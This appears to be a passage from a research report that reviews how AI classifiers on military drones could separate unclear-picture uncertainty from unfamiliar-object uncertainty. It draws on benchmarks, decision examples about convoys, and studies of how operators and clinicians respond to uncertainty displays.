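The noise variance is the aleatoric part, and the other two components make up the epistemic part. Suppose a drone estimates the range of a vehicle. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10 metres, the ranges still plausible given the training data have a standard deviation of 20 metres, and the drone's estimate is 30 metres from the average of those ranges. The aleatoric part is then 10² = 100, and the epistemic part is 20² + 30² = 400 + 900 = 1,300, of which the 900 is error the drone itself could have avoided.

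Wizgall and colleagues used three families of functions, four patterns of noise and two ways of spreading the training data over the inputs. Combined with 13 datasets, these gave 312 tasks, and they repeated each task ten times. They ran 17 methods, including ensembles, dropout, evidential networks, Gaussian processes and decision trees, and measured the rank correlation between each estimate and the true value.

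The correlations ran from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The best methods on both were SNGP-Het, a version of SNGP that also estimates noise, and VLGP, which uses one Gaussian process for the quantity itself and another for the noise around it. The worst were an evidential network and DEUP, which trains a second network to predict the first one's errors.

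The ranking of methods was fairly stable across datasets, noise patterns and families of functions. Tree-based methods rose about four places when the true functions also came from trees, but the best and worst methods stayed the same. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the variance among the plausible functions more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty. This supports the criticism by Jiménez and colleagues that the usual estimates miss bias.

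Some of the entanglement in the benchmark is real, since the true noise variance and the true variance among plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Some correlation is expected because noisier observations provide less information about the underlying function, which leaves more epistemic uncertainty where the noise is high. The table compares this true correlation with the correlation between each method's two estimates. In the last column, the epistemic part includes the model's avoidable error, which lowers the true correlation.

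| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess over the truth (variance only) | Excess over the truth (error included) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |

By the first of these measures, most methods are only slightly more entangled than they should be, a much milder result than Mucsányi and colleagues found. The ensemble had the least entanglement of the six but was not the most accurate, which can happen because two estimates can be suitably independent of each other and still both be poor.

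When evidential methods predict a number, the training data cannot determine how to divide the total variance between the two estimates. The epistemic estimate equals the aleatoric estimate divided by a learned quantity, ν, and the same overall prediction is possible with any value of ν. If the total variance is 100, a ν of 1 divides it into 50 aleatoric and 50 epistemic, a ν of 4 into 80 and 20, and a ν of 9 into 90 and 10. All three fit the training data equally well. In the evidential trees, ν hardly affected the ranking of the inputs, which was identical under the two estimates.

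Spectral normalisation looks more useful here than it did in the original SNGP results. Adding it to four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network raised the correlation of their estimates with the truth by 0.10 to 0.11, but it had no effect on ensembles or dropout.

These results all come from small networks predicting numbers from tabular data. Nobody has yet repeated the benchmark for classification, including of photographs, where shrinking disagreement in large networks (epistemic collapse) could change the ranking. The scores also measure only whether the estimates put inputs in the right order, not whether they are the right size.

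### White wine and red wine

Wizgall and colleagues used two of their wine tables to check whether a test of detecting unfamiliar inputs would have identified the same methods. They trained each method on white wines, then checked whether its epistemic estimate was higher for red wines than for white wines left out of training.

Red wines differ so much chemically from white ones that distance from the training data alone identifies them. The researchers therefore made a harder version by keeping only red and white wines at matching distances from that data. The remaining red wines differed in their combination of properties, with less sulphur dioxide but more acid. The table gives the AUROC for both versions.

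| Score | All wines | Wines at matching distances |
|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| True variance among plausible functions | 0.986 | 0.643 |
| Classifier trained on red and white wines | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The ranking closely matched that of the main benchmark on the full set but bore little resemblance to it on the harder set. There, the ensemble came first, and VLGP and SNGP-Het, the best methods in the benchmark, were barely better than guessing. The true epistemic uncertainty in the harder set was 36% higher for red wines than for white ones. The ensemble's estimate was 49% higher for the reds, VLGP's was 5% higher, and SNGP-Het's was 15% lower.

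Yet VLGP and SNGP-Het tracked the finer variations in epistemic uncertainty among the white wines much better than the ensemble did. An engineer who chose a method by its record on strange-looking vehicles might therefore choose badly for vehicles that combine ordinary features in a new way, such as a known hull in new paint. This single experiment, with only 134 wines of each colour in the harder version, illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is.

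The experiment also provides some support for separating the two estimates. For most of the neural networks, adding the aleatoric estimate to the epistemic one made red wines harder to detect, in one case lowering the AUROC from 0.950 to 0.619.

### Unfamiliar inputs and missing knowledge

The last two rows of the wine table indicate that even a perfect epistemic estimate would have looked mediocre as a detector. A classifier trained on both colours could tell the wines at matching distances apart almost perfectly, but the true epistemic uncertainty gave an AUROC of only 0.643. That figure comes from the third of the tests in which the true uncertainty could be calculated exactly, where the ensemble scored 0.645.

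Li and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because epistemic uncertainty concerns which of the known labels is right, while detection concerns whether the image comes from somewhere else. In their thought experiment, a classifier trained on unlimited familiar data would have no uncertainty left about its parameters, and so no epistemic uncertainty, but unfamiliar images would still exist. To illustrate this, they trained a network's last layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated its epistemic uncertainty with a Laplace approximation. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a network with no epistemic estimate.

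The argument is strongest for a simple model like this one, because the familiar data can completely determine its few parameters. A more flexible model can remain uncertain where it has no data, however much it has elsewhere. But engineers can't rely on this because of feature collapse. For example, when Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training categories with an AUROC of only 0.537.

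Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the point mathematically. They define epistemic uncertainty as regret, the model's excess error over the best possible predictor. The best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is

p_unfamiliar(x) / p_familiar(x)

This is how much more common an image is among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones, and it does not use the labels. If the classifier ignores new paint and correctly identifies the hull, the regret is small even though the image is unfamiliar. If it has learned to misread a type of truck that it sees every day, the regret is large on familiar images.

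They then compared 14 methods on image sets in which many people had labelled each image, using the spread of those labels as the best possible prediction. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels per image, they ranked the methods by how well each identified regret and by how well each detected unfamiliar images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, and 0.04 when they were very different. The regret ranking was reliable, with a correlation of 0.93 between repeated runs. On a set of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations between the two rankings were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

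Another popular test of epistemic estimates, choosing pictures for people to label, was no better as a substitute. On eight specialised image sets, even selecting pictures by their true regret generally gave less useful ones than selecting them by standard scores.

Their results also cast doubt on whether earlier image benchmarks could show that a method separates the two uncertainties. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric and epistemic parts had a correlation of 0.87, because the network made most of its errors on ambiguous pictures. A correlation of 0.93 between two estimates on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence against them. But if ambiguous pictures also have the highest epistemic uncertainty, a single score works nearly as well as two, and the data cannot show whether a method separates them.

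Paplhám and colleagues found two image sets on which regret and total error clearly differed, so separate estimates could have helped. They measured how far each method fell short of the best trade-off between regret and total error. Combining a method's two estimates reduced this shortfall by only 4% and 9% on the two sets, compared with using the better estimate alone. They conclude that testing separation properly will require new datasets with many labels per image, in which ambiguity and ignorance do not coincide.

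### Infrared, radar and aerial images

No published test appears to have measured how well the two estimates separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty on infrared, radar or aerial images with known amounts of both, though the closest work covers parts of the problem.

In *How Certain are Uncertainty Estimates?*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) built three Earth observation datasets. For one, they rendered aerial views of buildings from detailed three-dimensional models, added realistic noise and calculated the resulting aleatoric uncertainty. Another has ten expert votes on the land type in each image patch. The datasets include no reference values for epistemic uncertainty. Wang, Song and colleagues gave priority to aleatoric uncertainty because more data can often reduce the epistemic kind. That reason would be weak for a military user, who has few pictures of the enemy's newest equipment.

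Other studies test whether uncertainty predicts mistakes. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (Rey, Mnih and colleagues, 2025) tested whether various uncertainty scores could find errors and noisy regions in satellite images. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a system that detects drones in paired infrared and colour video. The system produces an evidential estimate of whether a drone is present and a learned variance for its position. The variance was better than the evidential estimate at flagging badly placed detections (AUROC 0.739 against 0.626), but the paper did not test whether each estimate responded to the kind of uncertainty it was meant to measure.

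*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) uses only epistemic uncertainty to recognise radar images that an adversary has manipulated. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) treats epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as independent measures from the start.

Results from ordinary photographs may not carry over to these sensors. In the video that Suttorp and colleagues used, 60% of the sequences involve thermal crossover, in which a target is about as warm as its background and fades from the infrared picture. This aleatoric uncertainty has no real counterpart in a colour photograph, and it can affect a familiar target as easily as a new one. Engineers could build the missing test with a rendering method like that of Wang and colleagues. They could render vehicles of known types at many distances and temperatures, in paint schemes that the training set either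 includes or leaves out, to vary each kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed.

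## Which decisions depend on the kind of uncertainty

Suppose a convoy is approaching the vehicle that the drone has photographed, and can either drive past it or take a detour. Driving past loses nothing if the vehicle is a truck and 10 points if it is armoured, while the detour always loses 3. If the probability that it is armoured is 50%, driving past has an expected loss of 5 points, so an operator who has to choose now should order the detour. This calculation uses only the overall probability, so telling the operator which kind of uncertainty is present would not change the right choice for either frame A (the distant smudge) or frame B (the new camouflage).

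Decision analysts have long argued that the kind of uncertainty should not change a final decision made on existing information. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) considers someone who is unsure of a probability itself, such as the chance that a nuclear power plant will fail. If no further information is coming, a consistent decision about a single event must use the mean of the values that the probability might have, however widely they spread. Similarly, the earthquake panel's review from National Academies Press argues that a rational person would accept the same bet on a coin just before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatoric, as just after it, when the coin has landed out of sight and the uncertainty is epistemic. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* concludes that describing uncertainty about probabilities is not worth the effort when people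 must take final action on the information they already have.

The argument holds only if the single number already accounts for what the model has not learned. A Bayesian prediction does this, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the usual framework for evaluating predictions, minimizing average loss, cannot account for epistemic uncertainty. A plain softmax score can therefore mislead even in a single decision. The boldly striped vehicle got 99.3% for "truck", which makes the expected loss from driving past only 0.07, so the convoy would drive on even if the vehicle were armoured. This is a reason to correct the number, but not necessarily to show a second one. If the agent detected that the vehicle was unfamiliar and lowered the score to 50%, the operator would order the detour without needing to know why the score was low.

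### When there is time to find out more

The kind of uncertainty starts to matter when the operator has a third option, such as sending the drone closer or asking a human analyst. Suppose each deducts 1 point and the operator has time for only one. As before, a closer pass can identify the vehicle only in frame A, and the analyst can identify it only in frame B.

| Choice | Expected cost, frame A | Expected cost, frame B |
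|---|---|---|
| Order the detour now | 3 | 3 |
| Fly closer, then decide | 2.5 | 4 |
| Ask the analyst, then decide | 4 | 2.5 |

Each remedy carries a 1-point penalty. The right one reveals the vehicle's type, after which the convoy takes the detour only half the time, for an average of 1.5. After the wrong one, the detour is still the best choice.

An operator who sees only "50%", and who meets both kinds of frame equally often, would lose 3.25 points on average with either remedy, which is more than they would lose by detouring immediately. An operator who knows the kind of uncertainty loses 2.5 points, half a point per vehicle less than with the immediate detour. If the detour lost them only 1 point, this knowledge would save nothing, because no remedy would be worth using.

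The earthquake panel describes a similar exception for decisions with long-lasting effects. If new research raises the estimated hazard above a legal limit, a building's owner may have to strengthen it at great expense, while a lower estimate saves the owner little. The owner should therefore allow for how much the estimate may move during the building's life. The panel stresses that what matters here is the epistemic uncertainty that new knowledge might resolve in that time, rather than the total. A commander planning a base's defences for the next year is in a similar position, unlike an operator with a minute to decide.

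### Several looks and several drones

Operators often combine reports, and then they need to know whether the errors are independent. Suppose each look at a vehicle gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of three looks is wrong when two or three of them are:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

Taking the majority answer from three looks lowers the error rate from 30% to 21.6% when the errors are independent. If the errors come from something the model has never learned, all three looks may share them, and the majority would then still be wrong 30% of the time.

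When three drones carry copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, the reliability of a unanimous answer depends on how much their errors are shared. If the errors are independent, all three drones are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer is correct in about 93% of cases. If the errors are fully shared, the drones always agree, and their answer is correct 70% of the time, the same as one drone's. In both cases, an operator who sees three matching labels would probably feel much more confident than with one.

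These are the two extremes. Aleatoric errors can also be shared, since the same fog can cause the same mistake in three successive frames. *UEVAVD* (2024), a dataset of targets photographed by drones from many positions, addresses the related problem of obstacles that hide a target from some angles. When an obstacle is in the way, another look from the same place would not help much, but a new angle might. Conversely, epistemic errors can differ between frames, since a model that wasn't trained on a type of vehicle may make different mistakes from different angles. The operator needs to know how strongly the errors are correlated, and the kind of uncertainty is only a rough indication of that.

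In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) propose distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty directly through joint predictions, which give probabilities for several answers at once. They imagine a network that gives even odds on whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. If the drawing is truly ambiguous, two people's answers are independent, and each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 25%. If the network only lacks data, "both rabbit" and "both duck" should each get 50%. They prove that a model can make good single predictions and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas good joint predictions guarantee nearly optimal decisions. Their add-on network, the epinet, gave better joint predictions on ImageNet than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using less computation than two of those networks.

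*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows how single predictions can mislead when choosing two films for a viewer whose taste is unknown. Two films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the viewer. Two others each have a 50% chance, but they are almost perfect matches, one for each of the two possible types of viewer. Picking the first pair leaves a chance of more than 10% that the viewer will like neither film, while picking the second almost guarantees that the viewer will like one. A commander who sends supplies by two routes, and needs only one delivery to arrive, faces the same kind of choice.

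The advantage of shared uncertainty is that a single check can settle many cases. Howard notes that when one nuclear plant fails, the probability of failure at similar plants must rise, sometimes by a lot. In the earlier example, ten vehicles have a camouflage used on only one type, so a patrol that identifies one has identified all ten, whereas checking one of ten distant smudges identifies only that vehicle.

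The closest measurements of how much copies of one model share their errors come from language models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. N agents whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4. Their joint accuracy was 67.6%, slightly below the 70.2% of a single agent. At the same correlation, three drones would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

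Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all pairs of models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and that more accurate models did so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 gave the right answer. Coalition partners with different classifiers shouldn't treat agreement between the classifiers as independent confirmation.

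*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It proves that, under certain conditions, training several models on the same data with different random seeds makes it exponentially less likely that they all fail together. Three drones could each carry a separately trained network without extra computation in flight, and disagreement among the networks would then be informative. But the conditions matter, because separately trained networks can all mistake stripes for the slats of a cargo bed.

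### Who can act, and how soon

The remedies belong to different people, who work on different timescales.

| Who | Time | If the picture is the problem | If the model is the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Minutes | Move the drone or switch sensors | Ask an analyst |
| Commander | Hours or days | Order lower flights or send other sensors | Restrict the classifier's use in that area |
| Developer | Weeks or longer | Add a sensor and train on its data | Label pictures of the new vehicles and retrain |

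Only the operator needs to know the kind of uncertainty for each vehicle as it appears. A commander can learn more from a daily count, such as forty unfamiliar vehicles in a valley that had two last week. Developers need the images. The agent should therefore record both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates, even if the operator never sees them.

*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for part of this table. If conformal prediction leaves only one plausible answer, the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise it compares its estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If the epistemic estimate is at least as large, it adds similar labelled examples to the training set. If the aleatoric estimate is larger, it takes another kind of measurement, cheapest first. For a patient, it might start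 with the medical record, then use blood tests and then microbial cultures. If several answers remain after the last measurement, it makes no prediction.

This is sensible for a hospital with past cases to label, but a drone can't retrain itself while it is over a target. The comparison also assumes that the two estimates share a scale. Hoarau and colleagues call this assumption a reasonable default, but the impossible combinations in small ensembles show that it can fail badly.

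Researchers don't agree on which cases to send to a person. For the restaurant reviews that CREDENCE classified, Mukherjee and colleagues recommend asking a human when only the aleatoric estimate is high, because the case calls for judgement, and collecting training data when only the epistemic estimate is high. Frames A and B call for the opposite, because the analyst can identify the new camouflage but not the smudge. The label alone doesn't determine the remedy, so someone who knows what the available people and sensors can do has to specify it in advance.

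### Three designs

One design shows the operator both estimates, for example "50% armoured; unclear picture: low; unfamiliar object: high". The operator, who may know that the analyst is busy or that there are air defences near the target, then chooses the remedy. This design requires the operator to understand both estimates, and this report covers experiments on that later.

A second design shows one number. If the number is sound, this loses nothing for a single choice among fixed options. Even when remedies are available, it may lose little if the operator can see the picture, because people can usually tell a smudge from a sharp image. But an operator who supervises several drones, or receives only text over a weak radio link, may never look at most of the pictures.

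In the third design, the agent uses the two estimates itself and shows only the result, such as "moving closer" or "object not recognized". Parts of this design already exist. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026) surveys drones that choose their own viewpoint, distance or sensor settings to get a more informative picture. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) separates a robot's uncertainty about what it sees from its uncertainty about what to do, and uses different remedies for the two, including looking again. The language-model agent in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) asks the user when different readings of a request would lead to different actions, and checks the facts when the request is clear but the next action is still uncertain.

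Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, work out when such an agent should answer, consult an expert or withhold its answer. It should choose whichever has the lowest cost:

answer: irreducible loss + reducible loss

consult: irreducible loss + fee

withhold: fixed penalty

The irreducible loss is the loss that even the expert would incur, and the reducible loss is whatever the model incurs beyond that. Suppose the loss is the chance of a wrong answer, the fee for consulting the expert is 0.1 and the penalty for withholding is 0.4. For the smudge, the expected loss is 0.5 from answering, 0.6 from consulting and 0.4 from withholding, so the agent should withhold. For the new camouflage, the expected loss from consulting is only 0.1, because the expert can recognise the hull. A commander could change the fee and the penalty without retraining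 the model, for example by raising the fee when analysts are overloaded.

The split clearly helped on artificial data. On three real datasets, one of images and two of sentence pairs, it added little information beyond total uncertainty once the models were well calibrated. Peale and colleagues suggest that either training or their method of grouping cases made the two losses rise together. The grouping would be a problem for the drone because it treats all images with the same predicted class and similar confidence alike, so frames A and B, both at 50%, could receive the same action. On the real data, having three options still led to lower penalties than a choice between answering and consulting or between answering and withholding.

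### Ambiguous faces and unfamiliar ones

*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, by Keito Inoshita and Takato Ueno, describes a system that routes images by kind of uncertainty. Five networks classify the emotion on a face. If their disagreement exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image as unfamiliar and refers it to a person. If they agree that the face is ambiguous, the system reports the emotion together with its ambiguity. Otherwise it reports only the emotion. The disagreement check takes priority, so an image with both problems counts as unfamiliar.

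Inoshita and Ueno mixed ordinary faces with equal numbers of artificially damaged ones and set the threshold to reject 70% of the damaged images. The system kept 18.0% of the ambiguous ordinary faces, compared with 9.8% when it used a single network's confidence score.

Both results are poor in absolute terms. Rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. The AUROC for keeping ambiguous faces while rejecting damaged ones was 0.424 with the epistemic estimate and 0.376 with plain confidence, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. Many damaged faces were still easy to classify, and the networks often disagreed about ambiguous ones. A drone that performed the same way would display "object not recognized" for 82 of every 100 ambiguous pictures of known vehicles, and the operator would not learn that a closer pass might help.

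A version that learned its routing rule from several uncertainty measures did better on types of damage absent from its training, but its AUROC was still only 0.476. The epistemic estimate was better at spotting pictures with no face, with an AUROC of 0.754, but worse than plain confidence when something covered the middle of the face, so it may also do poorly on vehicles under netting or trees. Plain confidence was also better for simply avoiding errors. Inoshita and Ueno acknowledge this and recommend separating the two kinds of uncertainty only when they call for different actions.

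### When the split is wrong

Each design fails differently when the agent misjudges the kind of uncertainty.

| Mistake | Both estimates shown | One number shown | Agent acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes new camouflage for an unclear picture | The operator orders a useless closer pass, unless the sharp picture gives the mistake away | The operator gets no advice and chooses a remedy unaided | The drone flies closer for nothing and may be shot down |
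| It takes a distant smudge for an unfamiliar object | The operator sends the smudge to an analyst, who can't read it | As above | The screen shows "object not recognized", and the drone keeps its distance |
| It takes a striped armoured vehicle for a familiar truck | The operator sees "99% truck" and two reassuring estimates | The operator sees "99% truck" | The screen shows "truck" |

All three designs fail in the last row, and showing both estimates may be the worst. Only evidence from outside the model, such as a spot check by a person, could reveal the mistake.

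For the first two mistakes, the convoy example indicates how reliable the split has to be. Suppose the split identifies the kind of uncertainty correctly with probability r. If the operator or the agent always follows it and has time for only one remedy, the average cost is 2.5r + 4(1 − r). This is lower than the immediate detour's cost of 3 only if r is above two thirds. At 80% the average is 2.8, and at 60% it is 3.1, so a split that is right more often than not can still make decisions worse. Since the epistemic and aleatoric estimates often rise and fall together in tests, engineers can't assume the split will be right more than two thirds of the time.

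If there is time to try the second remedy when the first fails, the average loss becomes 2.5r + 3.5(1 − r), and any split better than a coin toss is worth following. This favours agents that check the results of their actions. If a drone has moved closer and the picture is now sharp but the score is still 50%, the first diagnosis was probably wrong. The drone should then stop approaching and change its message from "moving closer" to "object not recognized". The message should also give the reason, as in "moving closer: picture unclear", so that an operator who sees that the picture is already sharp can call the drone back before it takes the risk.

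## What people do when told which kind of uncertainty they face

Showing operators separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty helps only if they understand the difference and act on it. Few researchers have tested this with people. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether people follow AI advice differently when they know which kind of uncertainty it carries. The paper describes this question as previously unexplored.

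### House prices with uncertain advice

In each experiment, 80 US residents estimated house prices. For each house they saw a few facts, such as the number of bedrooms and the living space, and made a first estimate. A simulated AI then gave them a price range, and they could revise their estimate. Holstein and colleagues measured reliance as

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (middle of the AI's range − first estimate)

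A person who first estimates $200,000, sees a range centred on $300,000 and revises to $250,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they move to the middle of the range.

In the first experiment, 40 people learned that the AI had "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and 40 learned that it had "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). A tutorial explained the term, and only people who then passed a comprehension test could continue. The range around the AI's estimate varied from 3% to 90% on either side. At 90%, an estimate of $100,000 has a range of $10,000 to $190,000, which is too wide to give much guidance.

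People relied less on the AI's advice when its range was wider, but the name given to the uncertainty made no significant difference. When the advice was nearly certain, the weights the two groups gave it differed by only 0.003. As the range widened, reliance fell faster in the "knowledge" group. Among people whose first estimate lay outside the AI's range, the fitted weight at 90% was about 0.42 in that group and 0.57 in the other. This difference in slope could be due to chance (p = 0.08), although the paper's conclusion presents it as a finding.

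In the second experiment, everyone learned about both kinds of uncertainty and then priced 16 homes. One group saw only the AI's range, while the other also saw a level for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was 0.446 with the levels and 0.475 without them, not a significant difference (p = 0.315).

People who saw the levels reacted to both. The table shows how much each level lowered reliance compared with "very low", again for people whose first estimate lay outside the range.

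| Level | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.134 | 0.033 |
| High | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Very high | 0.267 | 0.244 |

The two columns don't differ significantly at any level. When both levels were "very high", people ignored the advice completely in at least half of the cases.

In an exploratory analysis of advice with high or very high uncertainty, people who saw the levels rejected the advice more often than people who saw only the range. The difference was significant for aleatoric uncertainty (p = 0.026) and narrowly missed significance for epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues suggest that naming the sources made people more critical. But the comparison group saw no words, so the phrase "very high" may have led people to reject advice regardless of which uncertainty it described. A third group that saw one verbal level for total uncertainty would have shown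 which explanation was right.

### Whether people were right to treat both alike

Holstein and colleagues measured how far people followed the advice. They did not examine whether people followed it the right amount or whether doing so improved their estimates, and they list this among the study's limits. When people rejected more advice, they could have been avoiding bad advice or discarding useful advice.

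In the first experiment, people also had no reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. The advice for both groups came from the same 120 simulated examples, so it was equally accurate under either name. The middle of each range was normally off by three quarters of the stated uncertainty, so the width of the range was a reliable guide to the error. People only had to decide how far to follow the advice, and one reliable number for the uncertainty was enough for that.

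Neither experiment included a decision like that of a drone operator who can fly closer or ask an analyst. A new experiment could use the convoy example, with participants choosing between taking a detour, making a closer pass and asking an analyst. Some would see only "50%", while others would also see "unclear picture" or "unfamiliar object". The researchers would count the points lost. They would also need to make some of the labels wrong, to see whether people notice that the labels are unreliable and stop following them.

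In *Robust uncertainty representation in human-AI collaboration*, Cassenti and Kaplan (2021) proposed a related programme for the US Army, with experiments on how well users understand different representations of uncertainty when given different kinds of training. They particularly want to test displays that include the base rate, which an operator could mistake for evidence from the image. They argue that representations should match users' preferences so that people and machines perform as well as possible together. But users may not perform best with the representations they prefer, so the experiments would have to measure both preference and performance.

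The better evidence on accuracy concerns a single uncertainty figure. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues asked 445 people to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a student would pass a course. People were much more accurate with an AI's prediction than without one, and slightly more accurate still when they also saw its uncertainty (p = 0.049). The uncertainty figures were unusually good because the researchers had checked them against the right answers beforehand, which nobody can do for a vehicle in the field.

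Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the AI's uncertainty were more accurate than the AI itself, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its prediction. Marusich and colleagues point out that the people and the AI had the same information. But an analyst who can recognise a vehicle's hull under new camouflage knows something the classifier doesn't, so a warning about that vehicle might be more useful than these results suggest.

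### What prescribers want to see

Doctors may soon face a version of the operator's problem. Utah is testing an AI agent that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, and a bill in the US Congress would let AI systems qualify as prescribers. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs, three quarters of them physicians. The survey described two cases that an agent passes to a clinician because its confidence is low. In one, several drugs are defensible and the evidence doesn't clearly favour any of them. In the other, the agent's training data contains few patients like the one being treated.

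| Preferred screen | Several defensible drugs | Patient unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data only, with no suggestion from the AI | 15.3% | 46.9% |

About 60% of the clinicians thought the two cases called for fundamentally different approaches, another 10% saw minor differences, and 23% would have approached both the same way. The questionnaire never used the words "aleatoric" or "epistemic", so one sentence about the cause was enough for most of them to see a difference.

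LaRocco and colleagues recommend that the agent show no suggestion when the patient is unfamiliar. Clinicians tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and here the suggestion has no sound basis. Similarly, the drone would show "armoured vehicle 50%, truck 50%" for the distant smudge in frame A, and an unlabelled picture for the new camouflage in frame B. But more than a third of the clinicians wanted to see the options for the unfamiliar patient, so always hiding them would frustrate many users. A button to reveal them might be a reasonable compromise.

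The survey recorded stated preferences. Nobody had to treat a patient with either screen, and most respondents came from one university hospital system. The ambiguous case also differs from frame A. Several drugs may all be acceptable, like the three fords where a convoy could cross a river, whereas the vehicle in the smudge has one true type. A list of options may be less useful when only one is right and the picture isn't clear enough to tell which than when any of them would do.

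The results of the survey and the house-price experiments are compatible. In the survey, the clinicians chose what they wanted to see next, and most chose differently for the two cases. The house buyers could only decide how much to trust a price, and they responded mainly to how uncertain it was.

LaRocco and colleagues also asked who would be responsible if a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that the agent had prescribed and a clinician had approved. On a scale from 0 to 5, respondents gave the clinician 0.16 points less responsibility if the agent had reported high confidence than if it had reported low confidence. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory comparison, but it suggests that a warning on the screen moves some of the blame to the person who goes ahead anyway. Military operators may therefore care how a display records its warnings as well as what they mean.

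### The distinction in everyday judgement

People mark the two kinds of uncertainty in ordinary speech. Fox and Ülkümen observed that speakers tend to say "I'm 80% sure" about a fact they might have wrong and "there's an 80% chance" about an event that could go either way. A display could borrow these phrases, but they wouldn't distinguish frame A from frame B. Both vehicles already have a definite type, so most people would say "I'm 50% sure" about either. An operator told that a vehicle's identity is "down to chance" might not understand what that means.

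*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review for the US Department of Energy, cites a 2017 study by Juanchich and colleagues that compared statements such as "I am certain" with impersonal ones such as "It is uncertain". The effect of the wording depended on how expert the speaker was, so a phrase that works for a trusted human analyst may work differently for a classifier.

There is better evidence that people can use two separate statements about one forecast. Padilla and colleagues showed people plots of a forecast's possible outcomes with a verbal rating of the forecaster's confidence. People became more cautious when the outcomes were more spread out and also when the forecaster was less confident. Holstein and colleagues cite this work as a sign that people can process several sources of uncertainty at once.

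Friedman and Zeckhauser studied national security professionals, who often receive a likelihood and a separate statement of how confident the analyst is. They divided that confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the judgement might change with new information. Each part affected the professionals' views of a proposed decision differently. The last part is close to what the drone's operator needs to know when deciding whether to wait for another look. It is also easier to explain than the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

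Both studies suggest that people can handle a second statement about uncertainty. But a forecaster's confidence is a general judgement of the forecast's quality, and it may cover several kinds of uncertainty. People in these studies also didn't have to work out whether a machine was uncertain because its image was poor or because the object was new to it.

### Combat identification aids that answer "unknown"

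Soldiers have used a cruder warning for longer. In some combat identification systems, a device on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply identifies the target as a friend. If there is no reply, the system reports "unknown", because the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

The risk of hitting a friend when shooting at an "unknown" target depends on how often transponders fail, but the screen shows "unknown" whatever the failure rate. Suppose a soldier meets equal numbers of friends and enemies. If 20% of the friends have broken transponders, 17% of the "unknown" targets are friends. If 40% of the friends have broken transponders, 29% are.

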